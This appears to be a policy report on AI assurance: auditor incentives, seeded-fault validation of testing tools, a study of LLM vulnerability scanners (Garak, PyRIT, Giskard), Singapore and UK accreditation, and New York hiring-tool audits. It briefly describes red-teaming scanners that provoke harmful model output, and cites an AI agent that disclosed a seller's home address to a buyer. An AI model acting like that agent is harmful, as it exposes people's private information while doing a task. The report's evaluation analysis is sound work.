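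This is weak evidence against the worry that prices in such markets are unrelated to quality. But an auditor's reputation for honesty was valuable because the regulator knew the market. The regulator's head said it could tell good auditors from bad, and its own inspectors visited about 80% of the plants in a typical year. An employer or job applicant who reads a summary of an AI audit has no such knowledge. A public body that regularly tested AI systems itself might acquire it, and assurance firms would then benefit from being careful.

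### Could anyone back-check an AI audit?

Gujarat's back-checks worked because everyone agreed on what to measure. An engineering college could sample the same outlet as the auditor, using the same technology and procedure. Single readings still differed by chance because a plant's emissions vary from day to day, so the researchers averaged the differences over nine air and water pollutants before setting an auditor's pay.

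Some AI audits would allow a similar check. Anyone with the records of a hiring tool can recalculate how often it selected each group of applicants. But in the pymetrics hiring records, the overall ratio looked acceptable and the job-by-job results did not. If an auditor reported the first and a checker reported the second, both would be correct. The back-check in Gujarat led to a correction, but this one could lead to a dispute over which figure counts, which the auditor might win.

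Safety tests are even harder to repeat. Two teams that try to make a chatbot give dangerous advice will probably ask different questions and may disagree about which answers are dangerous. The developer may also have changed the model between the two tests. If the second team finds a fault that the first one missed, the reason may be the first team's carelessness or just luck.

A fair back-check would need a saved copy of the system, and both sides would have to agree beforehand on the data, the test and what counts as a failure. The shared methods that NPL is supposed to develop could help, but auditors might then look only for the agreed faults. Averaging would also be difficult for a firm that does a dozen very different assessments a year, whereas the auditors in Gujarat reported more than 13,000 comparable readings.

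Random assignment and central payment do not require an agreed measurement, so they may be easier to copy. On their own, they would remove an AI assessor's reason to please the client but would not give it a reason to look hard for faults. Assignments longer than Gujarat's annual ones would probably suit AI better. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex fields such as financial auditing, where a new auditor first has to learn the client's books.

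Researchers could already check published bias audits for one of the patterns found in Gujarat, a cluster of results that just pass. Many ratios just above the 0.8 threshold could mean that some auditors are adjusting their results, or that developers are adjusting their models until they pass. Only a repeat test on the same system and data could show which.

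## How assurance products and providers are validated

Repeat tests like those in Gujarat would expose an AI auditor who invents results. But if the auditor and the checker both relied on a tool that misses a fault, the repeat test would miss it too. Buyers of a testing tool therefore need to know how often it works, and those hiring an assessor need to know whether the assessor can use it well.

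Giskard and LatticeFlow AI, which have both won public money, have published methods and code, and outside researchers have measured errors in a 2024 version of Giskard's scanner. Assurance providers face more checks than they did when the UK government published its roadmap in 2025, but most of these checks cover how a provider is run or what its staff know, so they reveal little about how many faults its tests find.

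### Levels of proof

A vendor can back up its claims about a testing tool in several ways, which differ in who does the checking and how easily a poor tool could pass.

| Evidence | What happens | How a poor tool could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor demonstration | The vendor runs the tool on examples of its choice | The vendor picks faults that the tool finds |
| Customer testimony | Clients report that they are satisfied | Clients never learn what the tool missed |
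| Published method | The vendor explains how the tool works, ideally with its code | Nobody looks closely enough to spot the weakness |
| Reproduction by others | Someone else repeats the test and gets the same result | The test reliably measures the wrong thing |
| Seeded-fault test | A tester plants known faults and counts how many the tool finds | The planted faults are easier to find than real ones |
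| Agreement between laboratories | Several laboratories test the same system separately | All of them have the same blind spot |

A vendor's account of its own work can be accurate but omit what a buyer most needs to know. In 2025 the professional services firm PwC tested an AI tool that drafts emails to clients of the bank Standard Chartered, and used a language model to judge the drafts. PwC's *Building trust in AI* (2025) reports that this approach "proved particularly effective in scaling evaluations across many outputs". This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the model judged the emails correctly. PwC recommends that such judges supplement rather than replace human reviewers in important cases.

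A seeded-fault test shows how often a tool finds faults when used by the team that ran the test. If other laboratories get the same result, it does not depend on who ran the test. Medical laboratories make this kind of comparison by analysing identical blood samples and sending their results to an organiser. Governments have begun to test AI models together, and IMDA, a Singapore government agency, has announced a joint testing report with Japan. A true comparison, however, would require each team to finish its own test before seeing the others' results.

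### A seeded-fault test, worked through

Suppose an independent tester plants a serious fault in each of 50 AI systems, and a tool finds 40 of them. The best estimate of detection is 80%, but 50 is a small sample. A standard formula gives the range of detection rates that fit the result:

*interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is the share found (0.8), *n* is the number of planted faults (50) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 67% to 89%. A rival tool that found 45 of the 50 would have an interval of about 79% to 96%, so a funder could not confidently call it better. With 500 planted faults and the same share found, the interval would narrow to about 76% to 83%.

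The tool may also raise false alarms. Suppose that it flags 10% of sound systems, and that one system in ten is faulty. Among 1,000 systems, the results would look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty systems | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound systems | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All systems | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 alarms are correct, or about 47%. A clean result is more informative, because only 20 of the 830 systems without an alarm (2.4%) are faulty, compared with 10% of all systems before the test. The tool would suit a client who has the staff to investigate every alarm. A client who investigates three or four and finds nothing may start to ignore the rest, and the tool's 80% detection rate would then be of little use.

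The share of alarms that are right also depends on how many of the tested systems are faulty. If half were faulty, about 89% of the same tool's alarms would be right. A vendor could therefore make its tool look far more dependable by filling a demonstration with faulty systems, without misreporting any results. A buyer should ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

One weakness of planted faults is that somebody has to think of them. A tool might find 80% of the faults a tester can imagine but few of the others. The vendor might also tune its product to a set of faults it knows. An independent tester can reduce both problems by copying faults from real incidents, keeping them secret and replacing them often.

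### Giskard's scanner

Giskard's scanner looks for weaknesses in language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In mid-2024, *garak (2024)*, a paper on a rival tool, noted that researchers had not documented Giskard's framework in formal research and that it had a "focused but small" set of probes. A competitor's assessment is not neutral, but Giskard had made its code public, so others could test the scanner themselves.

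Researchers at Fujitsu did so later that year. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared Giskard's scanner with three others on four language models. All four scanners work in two steps. The scanner sends the model prompts designed to provoke a harmful or otherwise invalid response, and a component called an evaluator then decides whether the attack succeeded. A scanner can fail at either step:

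*detection = chance of provoking the fault × chance of recognising it*

To check the evaluators, the researchers labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand and compared their labels with the scanners' verdicts.

| Scanner | Maker | Prompts | Attacks it reported as successful | Largest margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garak | Associated with Nvidia | 3,947 | 11% to 82% | 26 points |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 330 | 7% to 45% | 23 points |
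| Giskard | Giskard | 190 | 8% to 57% | 16 points |
| CyberSecEval | Meta | 1,008 | 10% to 51% | 20 points |

The success rates vary with the model and the type of attack, but the margins of error are more worrying. For one type of attack on one model, Garak reported a success rate of 23% with a margin of 26 points, so the possible error was larger than the result. In the worst case, Garak's evaluator had an error rate of 37% in detecting successful attacks. Giskard's largest margin was about 16 points on a reported success rate of 20%, so the true rate could have been between about 4% and 36%.

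Brokman and colleagues rated Giskard and PyRIT as the most reliable of the four scanners, and both rely mainly on language models as evaluators. But Giskard's scanner made mistakes in both directions. In one case, a keyword check treated a single word as a sign that the model had refused, although it had agreed to misbehave. In another, the model refused a harmful request, but the scanner recorded a failure because its software had generated an extra requirement that the model could not meet.

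This is close to a seeded-fault test, and a major strength is that Giskard did not run it. However, it measures only how well the scanners recognise a bad response. Nobody knew how many weaknesses the four models had, so the test could not show what share of them each scanner would trigger. Garak sent about 20 times as many prompts as Giskard, and a scanner with a poorer evaluator may still find more faults if it tests more widely.

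An evaluator with a high error rate per response also does not necessarily miss faults at the same rate. If a model gives three bad responses and the evaluator has a 37% chance of missing each, the chance of missing all three is about 5%. This assumes the errors are independent, which is doubtful when they come from the same flawed rule. The study is also two years old, and Giskard's current product may be much better or just different.

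Brokman and colleagues propose that regulators set a minimum accuracy for evaluators. A scanner that fell below this minimum for a type of weakness would not count as a test for that weakness, however many prompts it sent.

Giskard has since published *Phare (2025)*, a benchmark for the safety of language models. Its acknowledgements credit a colleague with reviewing samples by hand and list the EIC, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, and Google DeepMind as funders. Subsidy therefore helped to pay for a published method that outsiders can examine and criticise. Funding from Google DeepMind, which develops AI models, is a possible conflict of interest, though Giskard disclosed it. Phare tests language models, not Giskard's commercial scanner, so even a good benchmark would not show that the scanner finds faults. The CORDIS summary of Giskard's EIC project includes a plan to validate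 the testing product but gives no results.

### COMPL-AI and the limits of reproduction

LatticeFlow AI built COMPL-AI with researchers from ETH Zurich and INSAIT, an institute at Sofia University. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) turns the broad principles of the EU's AI Act into technical requirements and matches these with existing benchmarks. One fairness benchmark, for example, checks whether a model's judgements about people's income depend on their sex. The team ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models and published the code.

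This openness makes the weaknesses easy to find, and the researchers point out several themselves. Every model got full marks for protecting users' privacy because the benchmarks could not detect memorised data in any of them. Anyone who reran the code would presumably get the same scores, which would confirm that the team had reported its results accurately, but not that the models protect privacy.

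The privacy result also affects the headline score, which is a simple average of five categories. Every model scored 0.99 or 1.00 in the category that covers privacy and data governance. Without that category, the average for Mistral-7B, one of the weakest models overall, would fall from 0.72 to 0.66, and the average for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest, would fall from 0.84 to 0.80. The category therefore raises every model's headline score, especially those of the weaker models, while hardly distinguishing between them.

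A seeded-fault test could show whether a privacy benchmark works. Researchers could train a model to memorise invented personal records, then check whether the benchmark detects the memorisation. If the model scored full marks again, they would know the benchmark was at fault.

Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results have no legal force. They designed it mainly for developers to assess their own models. A few scores for closed models came from the developers' own technical reports, because the team could not run every benchmark itself. These choices are reasonable for a research project but would be less so for a product that a company used to convince a regulator, and a client in a hurry might not read the disclaimer.

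### How to test a monitoring product

Deeploy's software monitors models while they are in use, so a single count of planted faults would not adequately measure its performance. A tester could change the data flowing into a model at a known moment and time how long the software takes to raise an alert. The tester would also have to count false alarms, meaning alerts raised when nothing had changed. A monitor that checks a model every hour and raises a false alarm on 1% of checks would produce about seven a month for each model.

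When Deeploy won its EIC award, it described its product's features and its plans for it. Such statements are the same kind of evidence as a vendor demonstration, and a prospective customer could reasonably ask for alert times and false-alarm rates as well. The customer could also ask for evidence that the software explains AI decisions accurately. A tester could check this by building a model that secretly relies on one piece of information, such as a postcode, and seeing whether the explanation names it.

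### Do the tests measure what they claim?

A test has construct validity when it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. A model could do well on a benchmark for medical reasoning because it reasons well, or because it has seen similar questions before. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles from leading AI conferences to see how the creators of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), their paper, warns that weak links between a task and the quality it is meant to measure can lead to unsupported scientific claims and poor policy, and it offers a checklist for benchmark designers.

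Later research has tested validity directly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure (2026)* adapts two established checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Convergent validity requires two tests of the same quality to give similar results, while discriminant validity requires that tests of different qualities do not. For instance, if a fairness benchmark and a general-knowledge benchmark always ranked models in the same order, the fairness benchmark might also be measuring knowledge.

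An assurance firm needs to know whether a benchmark measures the faults that matter before it relies on a tool that detects failures on that benchmark. The tool can find every failure and still miss those faults if the benchmark has little to do with them. A grant to validate benchmarks might help with this, but a grant to run existing benchmarks faster would not.

### What happened when 16 firms tested 17 applications

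Singapore ran one of the few public programmes to look closely at how assurance firms work. Between February and May 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, brought together 17 organisations deploying AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including the UK, France and Switzerland. LatticeFlow AI took part, testing a tool that gives investment insights to a financial institution's staff.

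The pilot's rules required an outside firm to test a real application. Testing only the underlying model or reviewing only the client's procedures did not qualify. The main lessons in the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) are that testers should focus on the risks that matter for the particular application, expect to create their own test data, look inside the application as well as at its outputs, and be careful when using language models as judges.

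Changi General Hospital's experience illustrates two of these lessons. Its application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up for individual patients. A standard summary-quality score may weight every fact equally, but a wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy report could make the whole summary useless. The testing firm Softserve therefore added two checks. It compared the facts the application extracted with an expert's list, and it ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see whether they led to the same recommendation. Both checks used ordinary code, so they did not rely on another language model to grade the output.

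Finding or creating good test data was difficult in 13 of the 17 cases. Five testers had trouble with access to the software or its speed, and five with confidentiality, privacy or security. In three cases, testers struggled to get repeatable results because the same input could produce different answers. Testers used language models to judge outputs in 13 or 14 cases (the report gives both figures), usually with human reviewers to check the judgments.

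Even the names of measures could mislead. The report warns that "faithfulness" may mean that a source supports an AI system's answer, or only that the source does not contradict it. Two laboratories could therefore test the same system and correctly report different faithfulness scores.

Most testers used a few hundred test cases because they had spent much of their time deciding what to test. A set of 300 random cases has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a failure that happens once in every 100 uses, but only about a 26% chance if the failure happens once in 1,000. Two firms ran tens or hundreds of thousands of cases, which would help catch rare failures as long as the evaluator recognised them.

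In an essay in the report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that happens 0.01% of the time. The correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the failure is only about 63%. This is probably a slip, and the essay is right that testing at random is inefficient. But a client who relied on the figure would be far too confident in a clean result, and anyone can check the claim only because the firm published it.

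The pilot cannot show how rigorous the testers were. IMDA and the foundation "sought no access to the actual results", perhaps because companies would have been less willing to take part if they had. Two applications had more than one testing firm, but the firms did different jobs. At Changi Airport, for example, PRISM Eval tried to provoke unsafe responses from a chatbot, while Guardrails AI simulated ordinary users with unusual requests. If the firms had done the same task independently, their results could have provided a small test of whether laboratories agree.

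The testing company Resaro introduced missing values, wrong numbers and logical mistakes into 100 queries to see how an anti-money-laundering assistant handled them. This tested the assistant. A seeded-fault test of Resaro would require someone else to plant a weakness in the assistant and check whether Resaro found it.

The AI Verify Foundation has continued the work in a permanent programme, which had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026, according to its *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). An organiser that arranges so many tests could plant faults in a few of them at little extra cost.

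### An older warning about governance tools

The UK government's roadmap supports its concern about quality by citing a finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. The figure comes from *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review of tools from around the world by the World Privacy Forum, a research group. The 38% refers to 18 tools that governments and international organisations used, according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*. The faults included measures of fairness and explainability that were unsuitable outside the setting they were designed for.

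That is about seven of 18 tools. Even if the sample were random, this result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 20% to 61%. The review also covered tools in official use, so the figure does not estimate how often startups' products fail. It is better evidence that a public body can adopt a tool without checking whether it works, which matters for governments that now fund such tools.

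Since December 2023, assurance firms have begun spending more time on language models, for which many of the older fairness measures were never intended. Over the same period, researchers have tested scanners and questioned benchmarks, and accreditation bodies have begun to check those who certify AI management. But the scanner errors and the uninformative privacy scores date from 2024, so faulty measures persisted after the World Privacy Forum pointed them out.

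### Accreditation in the UK

Clients rarely have time to validate a tool themselves, so they look for signs that the provider is competent. The UK's most developed system concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the standard to which Workday was certified. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* describes three standards that work together.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
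| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company that develops or uses AI | Leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and improvement |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | The body that certifies the company | Competence, impartiality and consistency in auditing any management system |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The body that certifies the company | Additional requirements for auditing AI management systems |

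UKAS has now finished the pilot that was under way when the UK government published its roadmap. In September 2025, UKAS reported that seven certification bodies were close to accreditation and another 12 were applying. BSI, the UK's national standards body, which also sells certification, was the first to be accredited and announced it on 17 November (BSI, 2025). ISOQAR had followed by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation for AI management* (2026), and LRQA has also announced its accreditation.

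A company seeking a certificate can therefore choose a certification body that UKAS has examined, which should remove some of the worst certifiers. During the pilot, UKAS staff watched certification bodies carry out assessments in the UK, the US, China and India, a more demanding check than reading their manuals. But an auditor who knows that UKAS is watching has a strong incentive to be thorough that day, a problem that Gujarat's unannounced back-checks avoided.

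### Why a certified company can still miss faults

A bank that uses an AI model to decide on loans may well deserve ISO/IEC 42001 certification even if its bias-testing tool finds only 20% of serious faults. The bank's policy might require a bias test every three months. An auditor could find that the policy is in place, a manager is responsible for it, the tests took place on time, and staff dealt with every problem the tool reported.

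The certificate would look the same if the tool found 95% of faults. The better tool could even make certification harder, because the bank would have more problems on file and more repairs to explain. The auditor examines whether the bank manages its AI in an orderly way, which a bank can do for years while using a poor test. UKAS examines the auditor, not the bank or its tool.

Certification can still help indirectly. The standard covers performance evaluation and improvement, so a good auditor might ask how the bank knows that its bias test works. Some companies would not test their models at all without an audit, and a tool that finds 20% of faults is better than no tool. But these benefits depend on the auditor's curiosity and the company's good faith. None of the three standards, as UKAS summarises them, sets a minimum detection rate.

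The same limit applies when the certified company is itself an assurance firm. The UK government considered accrediting assurance firms for their particular services, but found the services too varied for general requirements. It suggested that certifying the firms' management systems might be the most practical way to raise quality in the near term, because this shows that a firm will deliver a consistent service. Consistency is valuable if the service is good, but a well-managed firm whose standard test misses a certain fault will miss it every time.

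Officials were also wary of certifying assurance methods such as bias audits. They feared that certification would imply a consensus that does not yet exist and make it harder for firms to update their methods. These are fair objections to fixing one approved procedure, but a seeded-fault test would largely avoid them because it leaves the choice of method to the firm.

### A profession in preparation

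The UK government has instead concentrated on people. In June 2026 it launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium for an initial year, led by BCS, the professional body for IT. Its members include UKAS, BSI, NPL and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. BCS says that in its first year the consortium should deliver a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a map of the information assessors need from clients, and recommendations on data standards and the future of the profession. According to techUK, work on the code, the framework and the map was still under way in September.

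The skills framework and better access to information should mainly improve detection, as training seems to do for factory inspectors. The code is more relevant to honest reporting, since it is meant to cover independence and accountability. Its effect will depend on what happens to assessors who break it. A voluntary code is little deterrent to an assessor who can work without registering or who cannot lose a registration. Even a strict register needs a way to discover that an assessor hid a fault, and the planned first-year outputs do not include a programme of repeat checks.

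The consortium's members bring expertise and some self-interest. BSI sells certification and UKAS accredits certifiers, so both have reasons to favour a profession built around certificates. NPL, which runs the new Centre for AI Measurement, may counterbalance them. Its chief executive said at the launch that claims about AI safety should be tested "consistently, independently and in ways that stand up to scrutiny".

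In 2025, no accredited body offered certificates of competence. On 18 August 2026, UKAS accredited PECB, a private training company, to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. PECB (2026) describes itself as the first body in the world to gain this accreditation from UKAS. The certificates may help employers find people who know the standard, but they cover the management of AI, so a holder has not necessarily shown that they can find a fault in a model.

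### Singapore accredits the testers

Singapore has gone further than the UK by accrediting firms to run technical tests on AI systems. The Singapore Accreditation Council set up a separate scheme for certifying AI management systems (*Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025). On 14 October 2026, the AI Verify Foundation named the first five accredited testers, all of which had taken part in the 2025 pilot: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

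AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that each accreditation lasts one year and covers particular kinds of test. That specificity makes it more informative than a general mark of quality, because a firm that is good at testing chatbots may know little about AI agents. An agent can complete its task and still cause harm, which a tester who checks only the result would miss. IMDA's chief executive gave the example of an agent that arranged a visit to an online seller and gave the buyer the seller's home address without the seller's knowledge.

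The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria as they stood before the launch. Assessors compare a firm's testing services with official guidelines and examine its track record, finances and capacity. A firm must also commit to doing business in Singapore, a condition unrelated to competence, which shows that the programme is partly industrial policy. The foundation charges no fees and offers to introduce accredited firms to potential customers, in effect giving them a subsidy in kind once they have passed a check on their technical ability.

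That order is worth copying, although the criteria do not include planted faults or a minimum detection rate. The foundation acknowledges that accreditation does not guarantee a safe system, and that an assessment does not cover later changes to the system. Firms must renew their accreditation every 12 months, so the foundation could add a planted-fault test at renewal and publish each firm's detection and false-alarm rates for the kinds of system it is accredited to test.

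## What buyers purchase: market surveys and legally required audits

Published detection rates would help only if clients used them to choose an assessor. Surveys and interviews suggest that many clients buy assurance to protect their reputation or satisfy a law, although those whom a fault would directly harm do want to know about it. New York City required bias audits for some hiring tools, which created a small market for audits that perform a narrow calculation.

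### Who the 524 companies are

The UK government's count of 524 assurance companies comes from DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). DSIT commissioned the economic analysis behind it from Frontier Economics, which summarises the work in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*. Contracts Finder (2023) lists a £159,725 contract with Frontier, apparently for this work, that ran for less than four months. DSIT also used an online survey of 1,347 business leaders, 30 longer interviews and focus groups with 35 members of the public.

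Only about one in six of the companies specialises in AI assurance.

| Kind of company | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers that also supply assurance | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms, which sell other things too | 182 | 35% |
| Assurance specialists | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

DSIT did not count how many of the 524 firms work as third parties, but the UK government later described third-party firms as "a relatively small portion" of the market. The number of specialists is a poor substitute for that count, because a specialist may sell software that clients run on their own systems, as Giskard does, and a large consultancy may be fully independent of the client it audits. The government puts the number of UK-based assurance firms at 161, so most of the 524 are presumably foreign companies that do business in the UK.

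Together the companies generated an estimated £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is roughly their sales minus what they spent on other companies' goods and services. The specialists accounted for £0.36 billion, or an average of £4.3 million each. Since most of them are small, a few larger ones probably produced much of the £0.36 billion.

An earlier government study found only 17 specialists, and DSIT takes the rise to 84 as a sign of rapid growth. Some of the rise may come from a more thorough search. The counts also depend heavily on definitions. Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security* looked only for firms that protect AI systems against attack and found 66 in the UK, 14 of which did nothing else.

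The main drawback of the £1.01 billion figure for judging rigor is that it combines two very different products: technical tools for assessing AI systems, and advice, training and help with procedures. DSIT does not give separate figures for them, so the total could double without anyone testing more systems.

### From £1 billion to £18.8 billion

DSIT's first forecast put the market at £6.53 billion by 2035. Frontier Economics reached that figure by assuming that the market would keep growing as it had over the previous five years, even if many of the current barriers remained. That means growth of about 18% a year for 11 years, from £1.01 billion in 2024. Young markets often grow quickly at first because they start from almost nothing, so five years of fast growth are a weak guide to the next 11. The minister's foreword added to the confusion by saying the market could pass £6.53 billion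 "if action is taken", although Frontier's estimate did not depend on any action.

Ten months later the UK government raised the forecast to more than £18.8 billion, provided that "barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". It did not publish the model. The new figure implies growth of about 30% a year. The roadmap presented the sum as a minimum ("over"), but a minister later described it as the most the market might be worth ("as much as") in an answer published by the UK Parliament.

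For comparison, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the value added of the whole UK AI sector at £11.8 billion that year. AI assurance would therefore be worth about 1.6 times as much in 2035 as the whole AI sector was in 2024. This is possible if AI spreads through the economy as fast as many people now expect. UK AI revenue rose by about 68% in 2024, but almost all of that increase went to diversified companies. Revenue at firms dedicated to AI rose by only 9%.

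Social Market Foundation's *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year* had earlier announced a similar forecast, by analysts at another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that Britain could earn this much by 2030. The government has not linked its figure to theirs, and the five-year difference in dates is large.

Both official forecasts are mainly forecasts of AI use. DSIT calls assurance a "derivative product", meaning that demand for it follows demand for AI. It also estimates that clients might want to spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than they do now, a range too wide to help a funder much in deciding how much new supply the market could absorb. These calculations do not depend on whether the reports clients buy are accurate.

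### What clients say they want

*Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024) reports interviews with assurance vendors by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of British regulators. Many vendors said reputation was their clients' main reason for buying. They also saw a shift towards legal compliance, driven by the EU's AI Act and the New York law. British rules mattered less, and vendors said they were not yet ready to offer assurance for some of those rules.

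DSIT also found that most clients wanted to protect their reputation. This could lead a client to buy a rigorous evaluation, to find faults before they cause a scandal, or only a certificate, to look responsible. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups looked for familiar brands, recommendations and quality marks instead of detailed evidence, which suggests that a certificate has some commercial value. But they also cared who had done the assessment, and distrusted assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer.

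Neither the DRCF nor DSIT gives figures for clients who needed a report to win a sale, attract an investor or satisfy an insurer. Some of these clients may have answered "reputation".

DSIT's survey shows which products business leaders have heard of. Almost all knew of risk assessments (98%), performance testing (94%) and compliance audits (94%). Fewer knew of bias audits (62%), and only 35% knew of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Only 44% felt comfortable showing that their AI complied with existing British regulations, which suggests many potential customers for compliance help. However, leaders who have heard of a product have not necessarily bought it.

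According to the DRCF, large providers were more likely to sell full technical audits, while small, less experienced ones often sold a "hands-off governance audit". Programmes for startups therefore tend to reach the vendors that do the least testing. This could be a reason to fund them if the money pays for testers and equipment, or a reason not to if it helps them sell more of what they already offer. Some vendors warned that standards without enforceable rules could reduce assurance to box-ticking.

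### Buyers who would suffer from a fault

Economic theory predicts that clients who would suffer the consequences of a fault will want to know about it. The British armed forces, police and intelligence agencies fit this prediction. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people from government and industry for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. They found that these organisations wanted assurance because errors could lead to deaths or miscarriages of justice, because policy required it, and because they needed to separate what an AI product could do from what its seller claimed. Interviewees did not want suppliers to assess their own products.

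Their purchases partly support this. The police commissioned independent tests of the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition from NPL before a rollout, and NPL subcontracted a private company. An intelligence organisation, by contrast, had built its own review process and bought outside tools only for some specialist tests. The buyers who care most about faults may spend little with assurance firms because they have learned to do the work themselves.

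Others would like to buy more but don't know what to ask for. Karner and colleagues describe officials who cannot tell which providers are good, cannot share classified data with most of them, and have little money for assurance. One interviewee said some colleagues regarded assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem". Startups may also be unable to survive a short pilot contract that leads to no further work. A grant could keep such a firm going, but so would a longer contract, which would also give it a demanding customer.

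All this evidence is based on what people say. Vendors may prefer to say that their clients worry about reputation, and officials may prefer to say that they themselves worry about safety. A law that requires companies to buy and publish audits offers a chance to observe what those companies do.

### New York makes audits compulsory

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires yearly bias audits of certain hiring tools. The auditor must be independent, and employers must post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum score, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool after publishing an audit that shows a large gap between groups, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

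A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour each. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice about their tools. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit. Since each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one. The researchers call this "null compliance". They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26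 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

Other employers avoided the law by limiting their use of AI hiring tools. One told the researchers that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also reported that some employers had moved away from the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. This may have protected some applicants, but it created no work for auditors.

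Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) compiled the largest collection of these audits in *Auditing the Audits*. By early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, they had found 44 reports by 11 auditors. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. They found 2024 successors to just 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, almost all by the same auditor as before. Unpublished audits would add to the total, but a startup that had planned its business around this law would probably have been disappointed.

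### Audits that clients bought and did not publish

Some clients did pay to learn about bias but kept the results private. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Wright and colleagues, several of the auditors interviewed had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law but declined to post the audit. Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, hiring tools violated the four-fifths rule.

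Clients had a reason to stay silent. The maximum fine for ignoring the law is $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation a day. An audit that showed a serious gap could become evidence in a discrimination case that cost far more, so lawyers might reasonably advise an employer to risk the fine.

Some employers appear to have withheld bad results. Wright and colleagues found 386 published impact ratios, which auditors compare with the four-fifths (0.8) threshold, and only nine were below it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups before the study began, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but they thought it unlikely that almost every tool in use was above the threshold.

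Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits they collected included at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure differs from the earlier study's mostly because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. Each report in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios on average. If every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would include at least one. Readers will form very different opinions of the industry depending on whether they hear that 98% of ratios passed or that half of audits found a possible problem.

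In these cases, an auditor may have found the gap and reported it to the client in full, but job seekers still learned nothing about it. Neither better testing tools nor a grant to the auditor can fix that.

### How a narrow metric shaped the product

The law and the city's rules require selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They do not require them for age or disability, so an auditor could comply fully without looking for the kind of age discrimination alleged in the lawsuit against Workday. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino explain that their company made its compliance software by tailoring its existing, broader framework for bias audits to the law's requirements. That is a sensible way for a vendor to respond to what customers have to buy.

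Even for race and sex, the required figure can miss a serious gap. When a tool gives scores, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity, and an auditor who reports it has followed the rules. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and these are 16 men and four women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

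Auditors have even more latitude in choosing data. They may use records from an employer's own hiring, records pooled from several employers, or, if there are too few records, test data. An employer can therefore post an audit that includes little or no information about its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found several reports on the same vendor's tools with many identical results, possibly because of pooling. Pooling is cheap because one analysis can serve many customers, but employers can use the same tool with different cut-off scores and get very different outcomes.

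About 16% of the reports relied on test data, and at least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so the groups' results should be nearly equal however biased the real tool is, and an audit based on them should almost never detect that bias.

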